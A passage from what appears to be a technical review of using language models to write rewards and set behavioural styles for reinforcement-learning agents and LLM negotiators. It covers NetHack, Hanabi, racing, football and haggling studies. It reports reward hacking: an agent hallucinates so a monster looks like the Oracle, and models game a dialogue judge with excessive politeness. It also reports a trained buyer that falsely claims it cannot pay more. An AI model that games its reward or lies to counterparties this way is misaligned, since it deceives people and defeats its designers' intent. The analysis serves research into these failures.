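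Some of the rewards also seem to encourage exploration in general. Compared with the prompt without a style, the messages that rose most for the Gold Collector included "In what direction?" and "The door resists!", which appear when a player tries to open a door. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 rated these messages highly because there might be gold behind the door. That is plausible, but the same two messages topped the Descender's list, and opening doors was also among the most rewarded events under the general prompt.

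The wording of the prompts may have contributed. Llama 2 had to state the goal of NetHack, then received the user's style, and then chose the message more likely to make progress towards "the goal", which could mean either the user's goal or the game's. A final question about the style alone would have removed the ambiguity.

The Monster Slayer, by contrast, moved away from convention. Every NetHack player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on Motif's general reward. The general prompt didn't mention pets, so Llama 2 apparently applied the common view that people shouldn't kill them. Under the combat prompt, however, a message about attacking "the little dog" was among those that gained most. The requested style overrode the convention, and probably went further than most users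 would want.

### When two rewards combine badly

Users often want an agent that has a style and completes a task, which means adding two rewards. Klissarov and colleagues found that the sum can produce behaviour that neither reward produces alone. Their agent had to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, and received Motif's general reward plus 50 points for reaching her.

The agent almost never left the first level. It learned to wait for a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster happened to look like the Oracle, which the software counted as success.

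A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning led to an agent that went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The two prompts performed about equally well on the ordinary score task, so a designer who compared them there would not have noticed the problem, which Klissarov and colleagues call "misalignment by composition". A reward that combines a style with a task therefore needs testing on the actual task, even if both parts work well separately.

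### Labelling events while the agent learns

Motif's messages came from agents that were playing for points, so they might include few events that matter to an unusual style. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) describes ONI, a system in which a language model labels messages from the agent's own games during training, without needing a separately collected set. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 labelled about 810,000 messages over 2 billion steps, or roughly one for every 2,500 steps.

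Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning the labels into a reward:

- Retrieval stores a "helpful" or "unhelpful" label for each message and looks it up when the message recurs. A message without a label earns 0.
- Classification trains a small network to predict the labels, so it can also score new messages.
- Ranking compares pairs, as Motif does.

Classification matched Motif on every task except finding the Oracle, and ranking brought no clear benefit. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, retrieval became much worse but classification did not. The simpler labels lose information, because finding three gold pieces and finding three hundred both count as "helpful".

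ONI also provides a better test of whether the reward follows a style. Zheng and colleagues trained one agent to collect gold without killing monsters and another to kill monsters without collecting gold, and measured both behaviours in both agents. A comparison reward, based on how closely the words in a message resemble the words in the goal, produced two nearly identical agents, since both goals mention gold and fighting and word matching ignores "never". With the language model's labels, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat.

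However, the language model's prompt contained four labelled examples, which the researchers relabelled for each goal. They labelled "5 gold pieces." unhelpful in the combat prompt and killing a goblin unhelpful in the gold prompt. The examples thus gave the model the answers for the most important events, much as the explanations did in Kwon and colleagues' stubborn prompt. The prompt also defined "helpful" as helping the agent to solve the game, which conflicts with a goal that forbids going down the dungeon.

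In Motif's experiments, larger versions of Llama 2 led to better agents. When Zheng and colleagues repeated Motif with Llama 3.1, the 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter one. By 2024, a small model could apparently judge NetHack messages well enough for this purpose.

### Recommending actions

In some games, such as the cooperative card game Hanabi, several styles earn the same number of points, and the user only needs the agent to pick a particular one. In Hanabi, two players try to play cards of each color in ascending order, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints about color or rank. Hints are limited, and players must use them to communicate both which cards to play now and which to keep.

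Many experienced players use color hints for cards to play and rank hints for cards to keep. The reverse works just as well, provided both partners use the same convention. An agent can't learn from a points reward which convention its human partner has in mind.

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, let the user state the convention in words. Their method, instructRL, gives a language model the instruction, the partner's last move and a possible reply, and asks whether the agent should make that reply. The value ℓ(a) is 1 if "yes" is more probable than "no" for action a, and 0 otherwise. These values define a prior, a set of probabilities that represents the instruction's recommendations:

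p(a) = exp(β × ℓ(a)) / (sum of exp(β × ℓ(b)) over all legal actions b)

In the version based on Q-learning, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ × log p(a)

where Q(a) is the agent's estimate of the points still to come, and λ sets the strength of the instruction. Training uses the same sum when it works out which action the agent will take next.

Log p is exactly β higher for a legal action that is recommended than for one that isn't. Recommended actions therefore get a bonus of λβ points, and the agent ignores the recommendation whenever another action is worth over λβ points more. A second version, for the PPO algorithm, instead subtracts a penalty that grows as the agent's choices diverge from the prior.

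In a toy game, an agent learned part of its strategy from an instruction and the rest from points. Alice can see which of five balls are worth a point and calls out a number. Bob, who can't see this, picks a ball or quits. Hu and Sadigh instructed Bob to select the same number as his partner. The small language model they used couldn't tell when Bob should quit, but he learned from the points to quit when Alice repeated a number. All ten training runs ended with this intuitive strategy, while ordinary Q-learning settled on arbitrary codes that no human partner could guess.

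For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh used text-davinci-003, a later relative of the model that scored Kwon and colleagues' agents. The prompts described only the partner's last move, so there were few enough combinations to collect every answer before training, and model queries for the whole project cost about $200. They reduced the answers to 0 or 1 because the raw probabilities contained irrelevant preferences. After a hint that cards A and C were 1s, the model gave "yes" a 4% probability for playing card B and less than 0.01% for other cards that the hint hadn't mentioned. The cut-off treats all of these as "no". It would also remove a mild lean towards conventional play, unless the lean was strong enough to change the answer.

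Each instructed agent followed its convention, relying heavily on the type of hint its instruction named to indicate playable cards, while an ordinary Q-learning agent mixed color and rank hints. When each agent played with a copy of itself, the color agent averaged 23.78 points and the rank agent 23.92, slightly below the ordinary agent's 23.96.

Ten people then played one game with each of three agents:

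| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, person not shown the instruction | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, person shown the instruction | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

Each person played with the color agent under one condition and the rank agent under the other. The higher score came from knowing the convention, since the same agents did no better than the ordinary one when people had to guess it. People rated how well the agent's strategy fit its instruction at 6 out of 7 on average.

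People commonly use both conventions, and agents lose hardly any points by following them, so Hanabi doesn't test a style that goes against the agent's interests. By the formula above, an agent would follow such a style only if λβ exceeded the points it lost. The instructions were also close to complete rules, such as "if my partner tells me a color, play those cards". A user who could only ask for a "generous" partner would rely much more on the language model's interpretation.

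### Adjusting the weights of a reward

Game studios often already have a reward made of several measured parts, in which case a language model only needs to decide how much each part counts. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, tested this on a racing game with a reward of the form

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

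The four features f measure the car's speed, whether it leaves the track, its position across the road and how well it follows a set path. OpenAI's o3 received the goal in words and proposed the weights w. After an agent trained with these weights, o3 received statistics such as speed and the share of completed laps, and proposed new weights. A human expert did the same job with the same information.

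The table gives the share of test runs in which the car completed its lap. (The paper's abstract gives o3's first two results as 9% and 74%.)

| Round | Weights from o3 | Weights from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

o3 found a workable reward sooner, and the expert found a better one. The expert's collapse in the last round followed a doubling of the penalty for leaving the track, from 50 to 100, but luck also mattered. Over five training runs, the average was 13 completed laps out of 50, with a standard deviation of 21.68. The only five results that fit these two numbers are 50, 15, 0, 0 and 0. Identical weights therefore produced one perfect driver and three that never finished a lap, so a designer who trains a single agent could easily draw the wrong conclusion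 about a reward.

Afonso and colleagues prepared o3 for unusual requests by warning it in the prompt that it might have to "go against intuition", for instance by turning a collision penalty into a reward if the user wanted cars to collide. However, they tested only one goal, driving fast while staying on the track, which almost anyone would want from a racing agent. They mention cautious driving and keeping to one side of the road as other possibilities. Training a reckless driver would be a harder test, because o3 would have to weaken or reverse a penalty that is needed for ordinary driving.

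The weights are at least easy to inspect. If a user asks for a reckless driver and o3 proposes a large penalty for leaving the track, the user can spot the mistake before training begins. A language model could also set the coefficients a and b in Chawla and colleagues' negotiation reward. But o3 received only summary statistics about the car's driving, so it couldn't correct any aspect of the style that they didn't measure.

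### Choosing among styles the agent already has

A designer can also write all the rewards by hand and use language only after training. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, did this for simulated five-a-side football, where a match lasts 3,000 steps. They wrote a reward for each of ten aspects of play, including winning, shooting, passing, holding the ball, spacing and formation. Ten style parameters control how much these rewards count. Some are on–off switches and others range from 0 to 1.

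Before each training match, the software draws new parameter values. The agent receives them along with the state of the match, so a single network learns to play differently for different values. The software more often draws values that already lead to decisive play. Each value's sampling weight is exp(H_max − H), where H is the entropy of the agent's choices, a measure of how random they are, and H_max is the highest entropy among that parameter's values. Lowering the entropy by 1 makes a value about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn. This produced stronger agents than drawing all values equally often, but it gives the agent less practice at styles that are difficult for it.

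After training, a separate network translates an instruction into the ten values. Sun and colleagues built it on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and prepared 8,600 instructions, using 80% for training and 20% for validation. They report an average error of 0.671, the lowest of the four methods they compared. This may be a total over all ten values. It can't be the error per value on a scale from 0 to 1, because always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5.

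Given instructions for "tiki-taka", a style built on short passes, the agents had the most possession and made the most passes. "Park the bus", an extreme defensive style, produced tight spacing and many draws. With "all-out attack", they scored more than in balanced play but also conceded more, and they kept to the style even though it lowered their win rate. Adjusting a single parameter in small steps also changed the matching statistic smoothly, so a user can make the agents pass slightly more.

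The language model has no influence on the reward here, so it can't distort what the agent learns, but it can still output settings for the wrong style. Sun and colleagues also tried larger language models as translators, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's settings for "positive attack" led to rather conservative play. When a user asks for aggression and gets milder play, the style has slid even though nothing went wrong in training.

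A much stronger bias appeared when a language model had to choose styles without a user's request. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, Nair and Karim (2026) used hand-written rewards to teach five computer-controlled fighters how to respond to four strategy tags, such as "surround" and "aggressive". During fights, the language model Mistral 7B received the game state every five seconds and picked a tag.

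Mistral 7B picked "surround" in 83.8% of 2,430 choices, whatever the opponent was doing. Compared with fighters that had no language model, the squad's win rate rose from 11% to 24% against an opponent that switched tactics. The squad also won more often against an evasive opponent, but constantly surrounding an aggressive one backfired. Because the tags varied so little, much of the gain may come from surrounding the opponent rather than adapting to it. Comparing the squad with one permanently set to "surround" would separate the two explanations. Mistral 7B is a small model from 2023, so a current model might well choose more sensibly.

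Whoever makes the choice, the agent can only use styles that the designer foresaw. For example, an instruction can make the footballers favor their weakest teammate or waste time after taking the lead only if some combination of the ten parameters happens to produce that behaviour.

### Matching the method to the style

| Style the user wants | Suitable use of language | What the designer must provide |
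|---|---|---|
| Seek out certain events, such as fights or treasure | Score events | A text description of each event |
| Follow a convention with a partner | Recommend actions | A text description of each action, and a reward for points |
| Balance measurable aims, such as speed and safety | Adjust reward weights | A formula for each aim, and statistics on the results |
| Switch between known styles on request | Choose among trained styles | A reward for each aspect of style, and training that covers them all |

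Event scoring gives the user the most freedom, because nobody has to list styles in advance. It also gives the language model's own preferences the most influence, as the NetHack pet example showed. If a style depends on avoiding something, the designer should add an explicit penalty, since Motif's formula can't provide one.

For a style that lowers the agent's score, weights or style parameters are safer than recommendations, because the designer can reduce the reward for winning. Under instructRL, the agent is always rewarded for points as well as for following the instruction, so it drops the style when the style would lose it too many points.

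Some styles fit none of the four methods well, such as cooperating until betrayed and then holding a grudge for the rest of the game. Motif's judge receives one message at a time, and the Hanabi prompts contained only the partner's last move, so neither method would detect a betrayal from 500 steps earlier. A designer could write code that records betrayals and includes them in each event description. The language model could then judge whether the agent's response was unforgiving enough, but the designer would already have specified much of the style by hand.

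## When the negotiator is itself a language model

Kwon and colleagues' Alice was a small network that chose from a list of coded moves and had no style before training. A language model can negotiate in ordinary English without negotiation training, and its user can tell it to be stubborn. By 2026, developers had three ways to give such a negotiator a style. They could describe the style in a prompt, train the model on scores from a judge (another language model that marks dialogues against written criteria), or train it on an outcome reward, which a formula calculates from the final deal.

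Prompting costs almost nothing, so the other two are only worth the trouble if prompting falls short.

### Asking for a style in the prompt

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested prompting with real goods and money. In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person's answers went into a system prompt, the standing instructions for their agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without human help.

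Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

One participant wanted to come across as "nice and not a haggler", while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, then estimated what difference that request made.

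| Result | Effect of asking for aggression | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
| Sale price, allowing for the asking price | About +$1 | 0.275 |
| Price paid when buying | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

None of these effects is statistically significant. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explains almost all of the difference. The request for aggression had no detectable effect of its own.

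Asking for aggressive bargaining may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for buyers, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly −$3.30 to +$4.50. Anthropic estimates that buying through Opus rather than Haiku saved $2.45 per item, so aggressive instructions could have saved just as much without producing a statistically significant result. Participants also chose their own instructions, whereas models were assigned at random, so people who asked for hard bargaining may have wanted different things from people who didn't.

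The test measured sales and prices, but Anthropic doesn't report how aggressively the agents bargained. This is a bigger gap for a user who cares about style, because an agent that opened with a lowball offer and then gave in would have followed its instructions and still paid the usual price.

It does show that an agent could hold a much stranger style. A participant named Rowan asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent stayed in character throughout. After announcing that it could spend up to $100, the agent role-played wiping away a tear and offered $55 for a folding bike priced at $75. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and Rowan's agent bought the bike for $65. The bargaining was very conventional despite the distinctive speech.

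A style can therefore show in the negotiator's words, its offers, or both. Wording is enough to convey "cowboy", but a "stubborn" negotiator has to make different offers.

Prompts can change the offers too. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a language-model seller to be overly stubborn and firmly refuse nearly all offers. GPT-5.4 captured 44% of the available savings in its deals with a neutral seller, but less than 2% in its deals with the stubborn one.

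Two differences may explain why this prompt worked much better than the requests in Project Deal. The prompt told the model what to do with an offer, while Anthropic's analysis grouped every kind of aggressive request together. The buyer also had nobody else to buy from, whereas people in Anthropic's market had dozens of alternatives to an unpleasant seller.

Aggression can also have little net effect, because it can win better terms while making a deal less likely. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a tournament between AI negotiators in which aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they reached an impasse more often. Warmth was associated with better outcomes. Chawla and colleagues' selfish agents likewise got better deals from people, but people walked away from them more often.

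### Aggressive, fair and passive agents

Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally (2024), in *AgreeMate*, gave the same small model, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, three different personalities by prompt. Buyers and sellers haggled over Craigslist listings for up to 15 turns, each with a private target price. If s is the seller's target, b is the buyer's and m is the midpoint between them, a deal at price p has a fairness of

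F = 1 − 2 × |p − m| / (s − b)

A deal midway between the two sides' targets scores 1, and a deal at either target scores 0. A negative score means the price went past one side's target. With targets of $100 and $60, for example, a price of $53 scores −0.35.

| Buyer | Seller | Deals reached | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Fair | 85% | −0.35 |
| Passive | Fair | 80% | – |
| Fair | Aggressive | 78% | – |
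| Aggressive | Passive | 72% | – |
| Passive | Passive | 64% | −0.50 |
| Fair | Passive | – | 0.10 |

The prompts changed what the agents did as well as how they talked. Aggressive agents made more offers and counter-offers, and passive ones spent more of their turns giving information. Pairs of passive agents had the lowest agreement rate in the table and the least fair prices, so passive negotiation doesn't necessarily lead to an even split.

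But some of the behaviour is just poor bargaining. In one dialogue over a car charger listed at $12, the seller says the lowest it wants to go is $9. The aggressive buyer replies that the lowest it would pay is $9.50, which isn't aggressive in any useful sense because it is above the seller's price. The seller then asks for $10, and they never reach a deal.

AgreeMate was a student course project, and its figures deserve some caution. The test used 30 listings, but 85% of 30 is 25.5, so some negotiations must have been missing or repeated. A larger model presumably wouldn't bid against itself, but these results can't show whether it would keep to its personality.

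### A judge in a working price negotiator

Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, uses a language model to phone hotels and persuade them to lower their room prices. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, describe how they trained it. Their method, REPO, combines three sources of reward:

- A preference model, trained on 6,632 examples of better and worse replies, gives the main score M.
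- A judge deducts points according to a written rubric.
- Simple rules catch errors that software can detect, such as mixed languages or a badly formatted reply.

The judge's score and the rules' score are added and limited to the range from −100 to 100. If E is the result, the reward is

M × (1 + E/100) when M is positive, and M × (1 − E/100) when M is negative

The rubric starts every reply at 0 and only allows deductions:

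- 5 points for pressing on about the price when the hotel's representative is agitated.
- 5 points for failing to press when the representative is calm.
- 20 points for going beyond the job, for instance by offering to connect on WeChat.
- 20 points for continuing to haggle after the hotel has offered less than the target price.
- 30 points for treating silence as agreement.

Suppose the preference model gives a reply 2 points and the reply breaks none of the rules. If the reply ignores an angry hotel manager, the judge's deduction lowers the reward to 1.9. If it treats silence as consent, the reward falls to 1.4. The judge can lower a good reply's score but can't make a bad reply score well. This limits the damage from its mistakes, but also how much style the negotiator can learn from its scores.

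Under the rubric, the judge must output 0 for a new reply, however bad it is, if the earlier dialogue has already lost points. One mistake can therefore exempt the agent's later replies from the judge's penalties.

The rubric requires a style that depends on the other person's mood, and it has to correct both too much deference and too much persistence. Zeng and colleagues found that ordinary language models had customer-service habits, such as apologising too much and offering help outside their job. But the preference data contained a lot of haggling, so the trained model could also keep bargaining after the hotel had agreed.

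Three human experts rated the resulting dialogues at 4.63 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for the untrained model and 4.30 for the next-best training method. In a live test on 9,653 conversations, the agent got the target price cut for 25.3% of requests. The older system, which classified callers' intent, got it for 19.3%. The live test shows that the full system works, but not how much the judge contributed, because the two systems differed in almost everything else.

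### Rewarding a model for staying in character

REPO's judge scores one fixed manner of selling. A more general approach is to give the model any persona and reward it for staying in character. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) did this for three roles: a chat partner, a student and a patient in counselling. None of them was a negotiator, but they drifted out of character, as a model playing a stubborn negotiator can. Simulated students gave up their preferred way of learning when the teacher favoured another, and simulated patients with depression became cheerful after a few kind words.

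The judge receives the persona P and one line of dialogue at a time, and answers 1 if the line fits and 0 if it doesn't. For a dialogue in which the model speaks T times, its consistency is

C = (J(P, line 1) + J(P, line 2) + … + J(P, line T)) / T

The model receives a separate reward for every line, which gives it much more information than Alice got from a single yes or no at the end of a negotiation.

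Training raised consistency by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. These must be relative gains, because the untrained model scored about 0.62 as a chat partner in an earlier comparison, and adding 58.5 percentage points would take it past the maximum of 1. A relative gain takes it to about 0.98. Consistency was scored with the same measure used as the reward, which favors the method, but people who read ten of the new dialogues also found them consistent.

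Training on a judge's scores can keep a model in a persona that its ordinary training works against. It is less clear whether this carries over to bargaining, where staying in character can hurt the outcome. A model playing a depressed patient loses nothing in the dialogue by staying depressed, but one playing a stubborn seller may lose the sale if it never concedes.

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may penalise justified changes of tone or view, which are often what a negotiation is meant to produce. The judge, like Motif's, scores each line without the lines before it, so its score would not reflect an earlier betrayal that explains a grudge. A second measure in the paper compares each line with the earlier ones, but it might well treat a justified switch from friendly to hostile as a contradiction.

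### Training opposed personas to agree

In the experiments above, the model is rewarded for keeping a persona. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) assigned personas but rewarded something else. They wrote 25 pairs of personas with opposing aims, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, and had two copies of Qwen3-14B argue over 1,100 dilemmas. They trained one copy and kept the other frozen at the current version.

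A dialogue worked like this:

1. The two personas take turns proposing solutions. Their instructions are to stay true to their own aim, take account of the other's, and promote "collective agency", a broad ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality.
2. After each round, GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. They get at most seven rounds.
3. If they agree, the learning copy writes up the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5 for collective agency.
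4. If they don't agree, the reward is 0.

The training algorithm, GRPO, runs eight dialogues on the same dilemma with the same personas and compares their rewards. Each dialogue gets the credit

A = (its reward − the group's average) / (the group's standard deviation)

Suppose seven of the eight negotiations end in a plan that scores 4, and the last ends without agreement and scores 0. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.32. Each agreement gets a credit of about +0.4 and the failure gets about −2.6, so the penalty for holding out is seven times as large as the credit for any one agreement.

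During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds before an agreement fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 compared the trained and original models' solutions to new conflicts, and chose the trained model's in 63% of the cases where it gave a consistent answer.

Nobody measured whether the agents stayed faithful to their personas. The judge that sets the reward scores the written plan only as an answer to the dilemma, so an agent that gives up its persona's aim in the first round can receive as high a reward as one that finds a clever way to satisfy both sides. Anantaprayoon and colleagues themselves warn that faster agreement may be a sign of premature compromise.

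The paper's example dilemma shows why it's hard to tell. A client confesses to a therapist that someone else is in prison for the client's crime. One persona wants to protect confidentiality, and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model's plan is to guide the client toward confessing voluntarily, which keeps the therapist's promise. The plan includes the claim that it "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", but the client can refuse to confess. The persona that wanted justice accepted a possible exoneration as if it were certain.

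The original model's plan had a similar weakness, so training may not have caused this one. A direct test would score how well each persona's aim is met, before and after training. If both scores rise, the model has learned to find better solutions, but if one falls while agreement rises, it has learned to concede. Without that test, either change could explain the rise from 91% to 97%. The difference may not matter to a user who wants an agreeable mediator, but this kind of training rewards the wrong behavior for someone who wants an advocate.

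### Politeness that nobody requested

That setup favored agreement by design, because a failed dialogue received no reward. A judge can also push a model toward accommodation when its criteria don't mention it.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A judge built on the same model compared each prediction with the real reply and gave it up to 2 points, based on whether the meaning was similar and whether any information was missing. In one version of the experiment, the model wrote out its reasoning before replying.

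The scores rose steadily, to about 1.4 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, but the replies became less human. When two people compared the models' replies with real ones, without knowing which was which, the untrained model won 36.5% of the comparisons and the models trained on the judge's scores won none.

The models had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies full of repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. A reply that reassures the other person, repeats what they said and asks a few kind questions probably contains most of what the real reply did, so the judge finds little missing. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a length-based reward, the models found other tricks.

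The model wasn't negotiating, and the judge was very small. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive for Gandhi and colleagues to use for training. They had also considered rewarding style directly, but decided against it because even the best judge's style scores matched human ratings poorly. So the study shows that this kind of failure can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it would happen with a strong judge and a clear rubric.

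In a negotiation, a seller whose user asked for bluntness might start every refusal with thanks and sympathy, because a judge tends to score such messages well. The seller would no longer be blunt, but it could still be stubborn and refuse to lower its price. If the judge also treats concessions as courtesy, the seller may learn to concede too. Anyone checking a trained negotiator therefore needs to look at its offers separately from its wording.

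### Rewarding the deal itself

With an outcome reward there is no judge to flatter. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, on products from a dataset of Amazon prices. If B is the buyer's budget, C is the seller's cost and P is the final price, a deal earns

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

limited to the range from −1 to 1. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, buying at $35 earns 0.75 and buying at $50 earns 0. Failing to reach a deal also earns 0. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation and earns −1. Sometimes the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's budget, and then the best the buyer can do is walk away.

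Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget and gave in quickly. Its behaviour then changed in four stages:

1. It learned to open much lower, and captured more of the savings.
2. Its openings became so low that sellers walked away, and the number of deals fell.
3. It raised its openings a little, and the deals came back.
4. It lowered them again and talked for longer, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

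The table gives the results on new products with a neutral seller.

| Buyer | Deals reached | Savings captured per deal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.4% | 24% | 0.01 |
| After training | 92.0% | 84% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4, with high reasoning | 91.8% | 44% | 0.40 |

In one example, the buyer has $56 to spend on a beauty product. Before training, it opens at $50 and jumps straight to $56 when the seller asks for $60. After training, it offers $10, then $25, then $30, falsely says that it can go no higher, and gets the product at that price. Nothing in the formula discourages lying.

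The trained buyer's style is recognisably competitive, although nobody specified a style. Against a seller prompted to beg for a higher price, it earned 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. Against a seller prompted to be stubborn, it earned only 0.12, but GPT-5.4 earned nothing.

The trained buyer's success depended partly on the seller it had practised with, as it did for Alice and Bob. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the buyer reached a deal in only 75% of negotiations. Liu and colleagues give 0.408 for both its average reward and the savings it captured per deal. The two figures can't both be right if the negotiations without a deal earned nothing, so the true reward may be nearer 0.31, which is still well above GPT-5.4's as the buyer.

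Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers instead, using four sizes of Google's Gemma 4. Their contracts had seven to ten terms, such as price, trim and service plan, so a good seller could concede a term worth little to it in exchange for one worth more. The reward for a deal ranged from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best, minus small penalties for badly formatted or very long negotiations. If the negotiation ended without a deal, the reward was −0.3.

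Training made the sellers' openings bolder here too. Before training, the sellers named a specific term in their first message in at most 26% of negotiations. The largest trained seller did so in 99.7%. On average, its opening would have earned it 0.757 if the buyer had accepted, and the final deals were worth 0.135 less. The researchers chose these measures after they had the results, and they don't claim the openings caused the better scores.

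The trained sellers were polite. In one negotiation over a car, the buyer offered $40,000. The seller thanked the buyer for being flexible and accepted on condition that the deal included a service plan and accessories. One of the smallest sellers, trained at a very high learning rate, began 53.4% of its messages with "I appreciate". No judge had rewarded that phrase, so a negotiator's courtesy may just be a habit that training happened to amplify, rather than proof that it has learned to game a judge.

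Outcome rewards don't always make a negotiator tougher. Tabacof and Joglekar describe an earlier project by Bergemann and colleagues, who trained two sizes of Qwen3 to bargain over a single price. Reinforcement learning brought the share of completed deals back up but reduced the surplus, the total gain from the deals. An agent that had become less willing to walk away from bad offers would produce this pattern, but the two figures alone can't prove that this happened.

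### Does leaving out the judge leave out the strategy?

Tabacof and Joglekar chose not to reward individual moves because a judge or a rule about concessions would then have to decide which moves were good. Either would build in the strategy that the seller was supposed to discover for itself.

This is a strong argument for a researcher who wants to know which bargaining strategies work. A judge that penalized low openings would have stopped Liu and colleagues' buyer from ever offering $10. But a user who asks for a stubborn agent has already chosen the strategy and wants the agent trained to use it.

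The formula also favors a particular strategy. No deal earns −0.3 and the worst possible contract earns 0, so the seller should accept any contract rather than let the negotiation fail. Tabacof and Joglekar acknowledge that their seller has no outside option. The formula therefore rules out a seller who would rather lose a sale than accept an insulting price.

Changing that number changes the style. If the seller earned 0.6 for reaching no deal, it would do better to refuse any contract that gave it less. This is close to the behavior of the user in the ultimatum game who rejects anything below 60%, and it requires no examples, no explanation and no judge that might be biased toward an even split. A designer who wants a tough negotiator should probably try this before writing a rubric.

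But a formula still can't reward a style that shows only in the words. If one agent talks like a cowboy and another like an accountant, and both buy the bike for $65, the formula must give them the same reward. Getting the cowboy style therefore takes either a judge that scores the wording or a prompt that the model follows without further training.

An outcome reward is hard to combine with a judge's score. In REPO's formula, the judge's score scales the main reward up or down. If the main reward were Liu and colleagues' formula, a failed negotiation would get 0 regardless of the judge's score, so a stubborn buyer would get no credit for holding out until the negotiation failed. Adding the two scores would solve that problem, but the agent could then get points for using the right style even when it failed to reach a deal.

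## Testing whether the rewards slid toward fair or cooperative play

Labelling accuracy doesn't show whether a language-model reward's mistakes are random or consistently favour even splits or agreement. Random mistakes slow training down, but the agent can still learn the user's style from the correct verdicts. If the mistakes are biased, the agent learns to play conventionally instead. Detecting this bias requires episodes where the user's style and conventional play lead to different verdicts.

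### Scoring the same episodes three times

As well as the style rule s(e), the test needs a conventional verdict c(e), which is 1 if a typical person would approve of the agent's behaviour in episode e and 0 otherwise. The experimenters should write both down before they see any of the language model's verdicts. They then do the following:

1. Choose a fixed set of episodes, including plenty where s(e) and c(e) differ.
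2. Have the language model score every episode under three prompts: one with the user's style, one with no style and one with the opposite style. The rest of the prompt stays the same, including any instruction to reason step by step.
3. Calculate labelling accuracy under the user's style separately for the episodes where s(e) and c(e) differ and for those where they match.

The outcome in Chicken that gives both players 2 would be useless for testing whether the rewards slid toward fair or cooperative play, because it satisfies all four goals that Kwon and colleagues tested.

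If d is the share of episodes where the two verdicts differ, overall accuracy is

A = (1 − d) × A_same + d × A_diff

and a simple measure of the slide is

A_same − A_diff

Random mistakes lower both terms equally, so the difference stays near 0. A scorer that ignores the style and always gives the conventional verdict gets a difference of 1.

Prompting the model without a style shows what it approves of by default, which may differ from the experimenters' guess about convention. They might expect a model to approve of rejecting any offer under half, for example, when it approves only of rejecting offers under 30%. They can then replace their guess with the model's default and recalculate. But a model has a default only if its answers without a style are consistent. GPT-3's answers in the matrix games were close to random when the prompt named no goal, so it had no default there for its verdicts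 to slide toward.

Testing the opposite style can reveal a scorer that gives the same answer whatever the user wants. Kwon and colleagues ran a similar test in their pilot study by swapping the users' labels, but they compared the trained agents rather than the scorer's verdicts.

### The 60% user as a worked example

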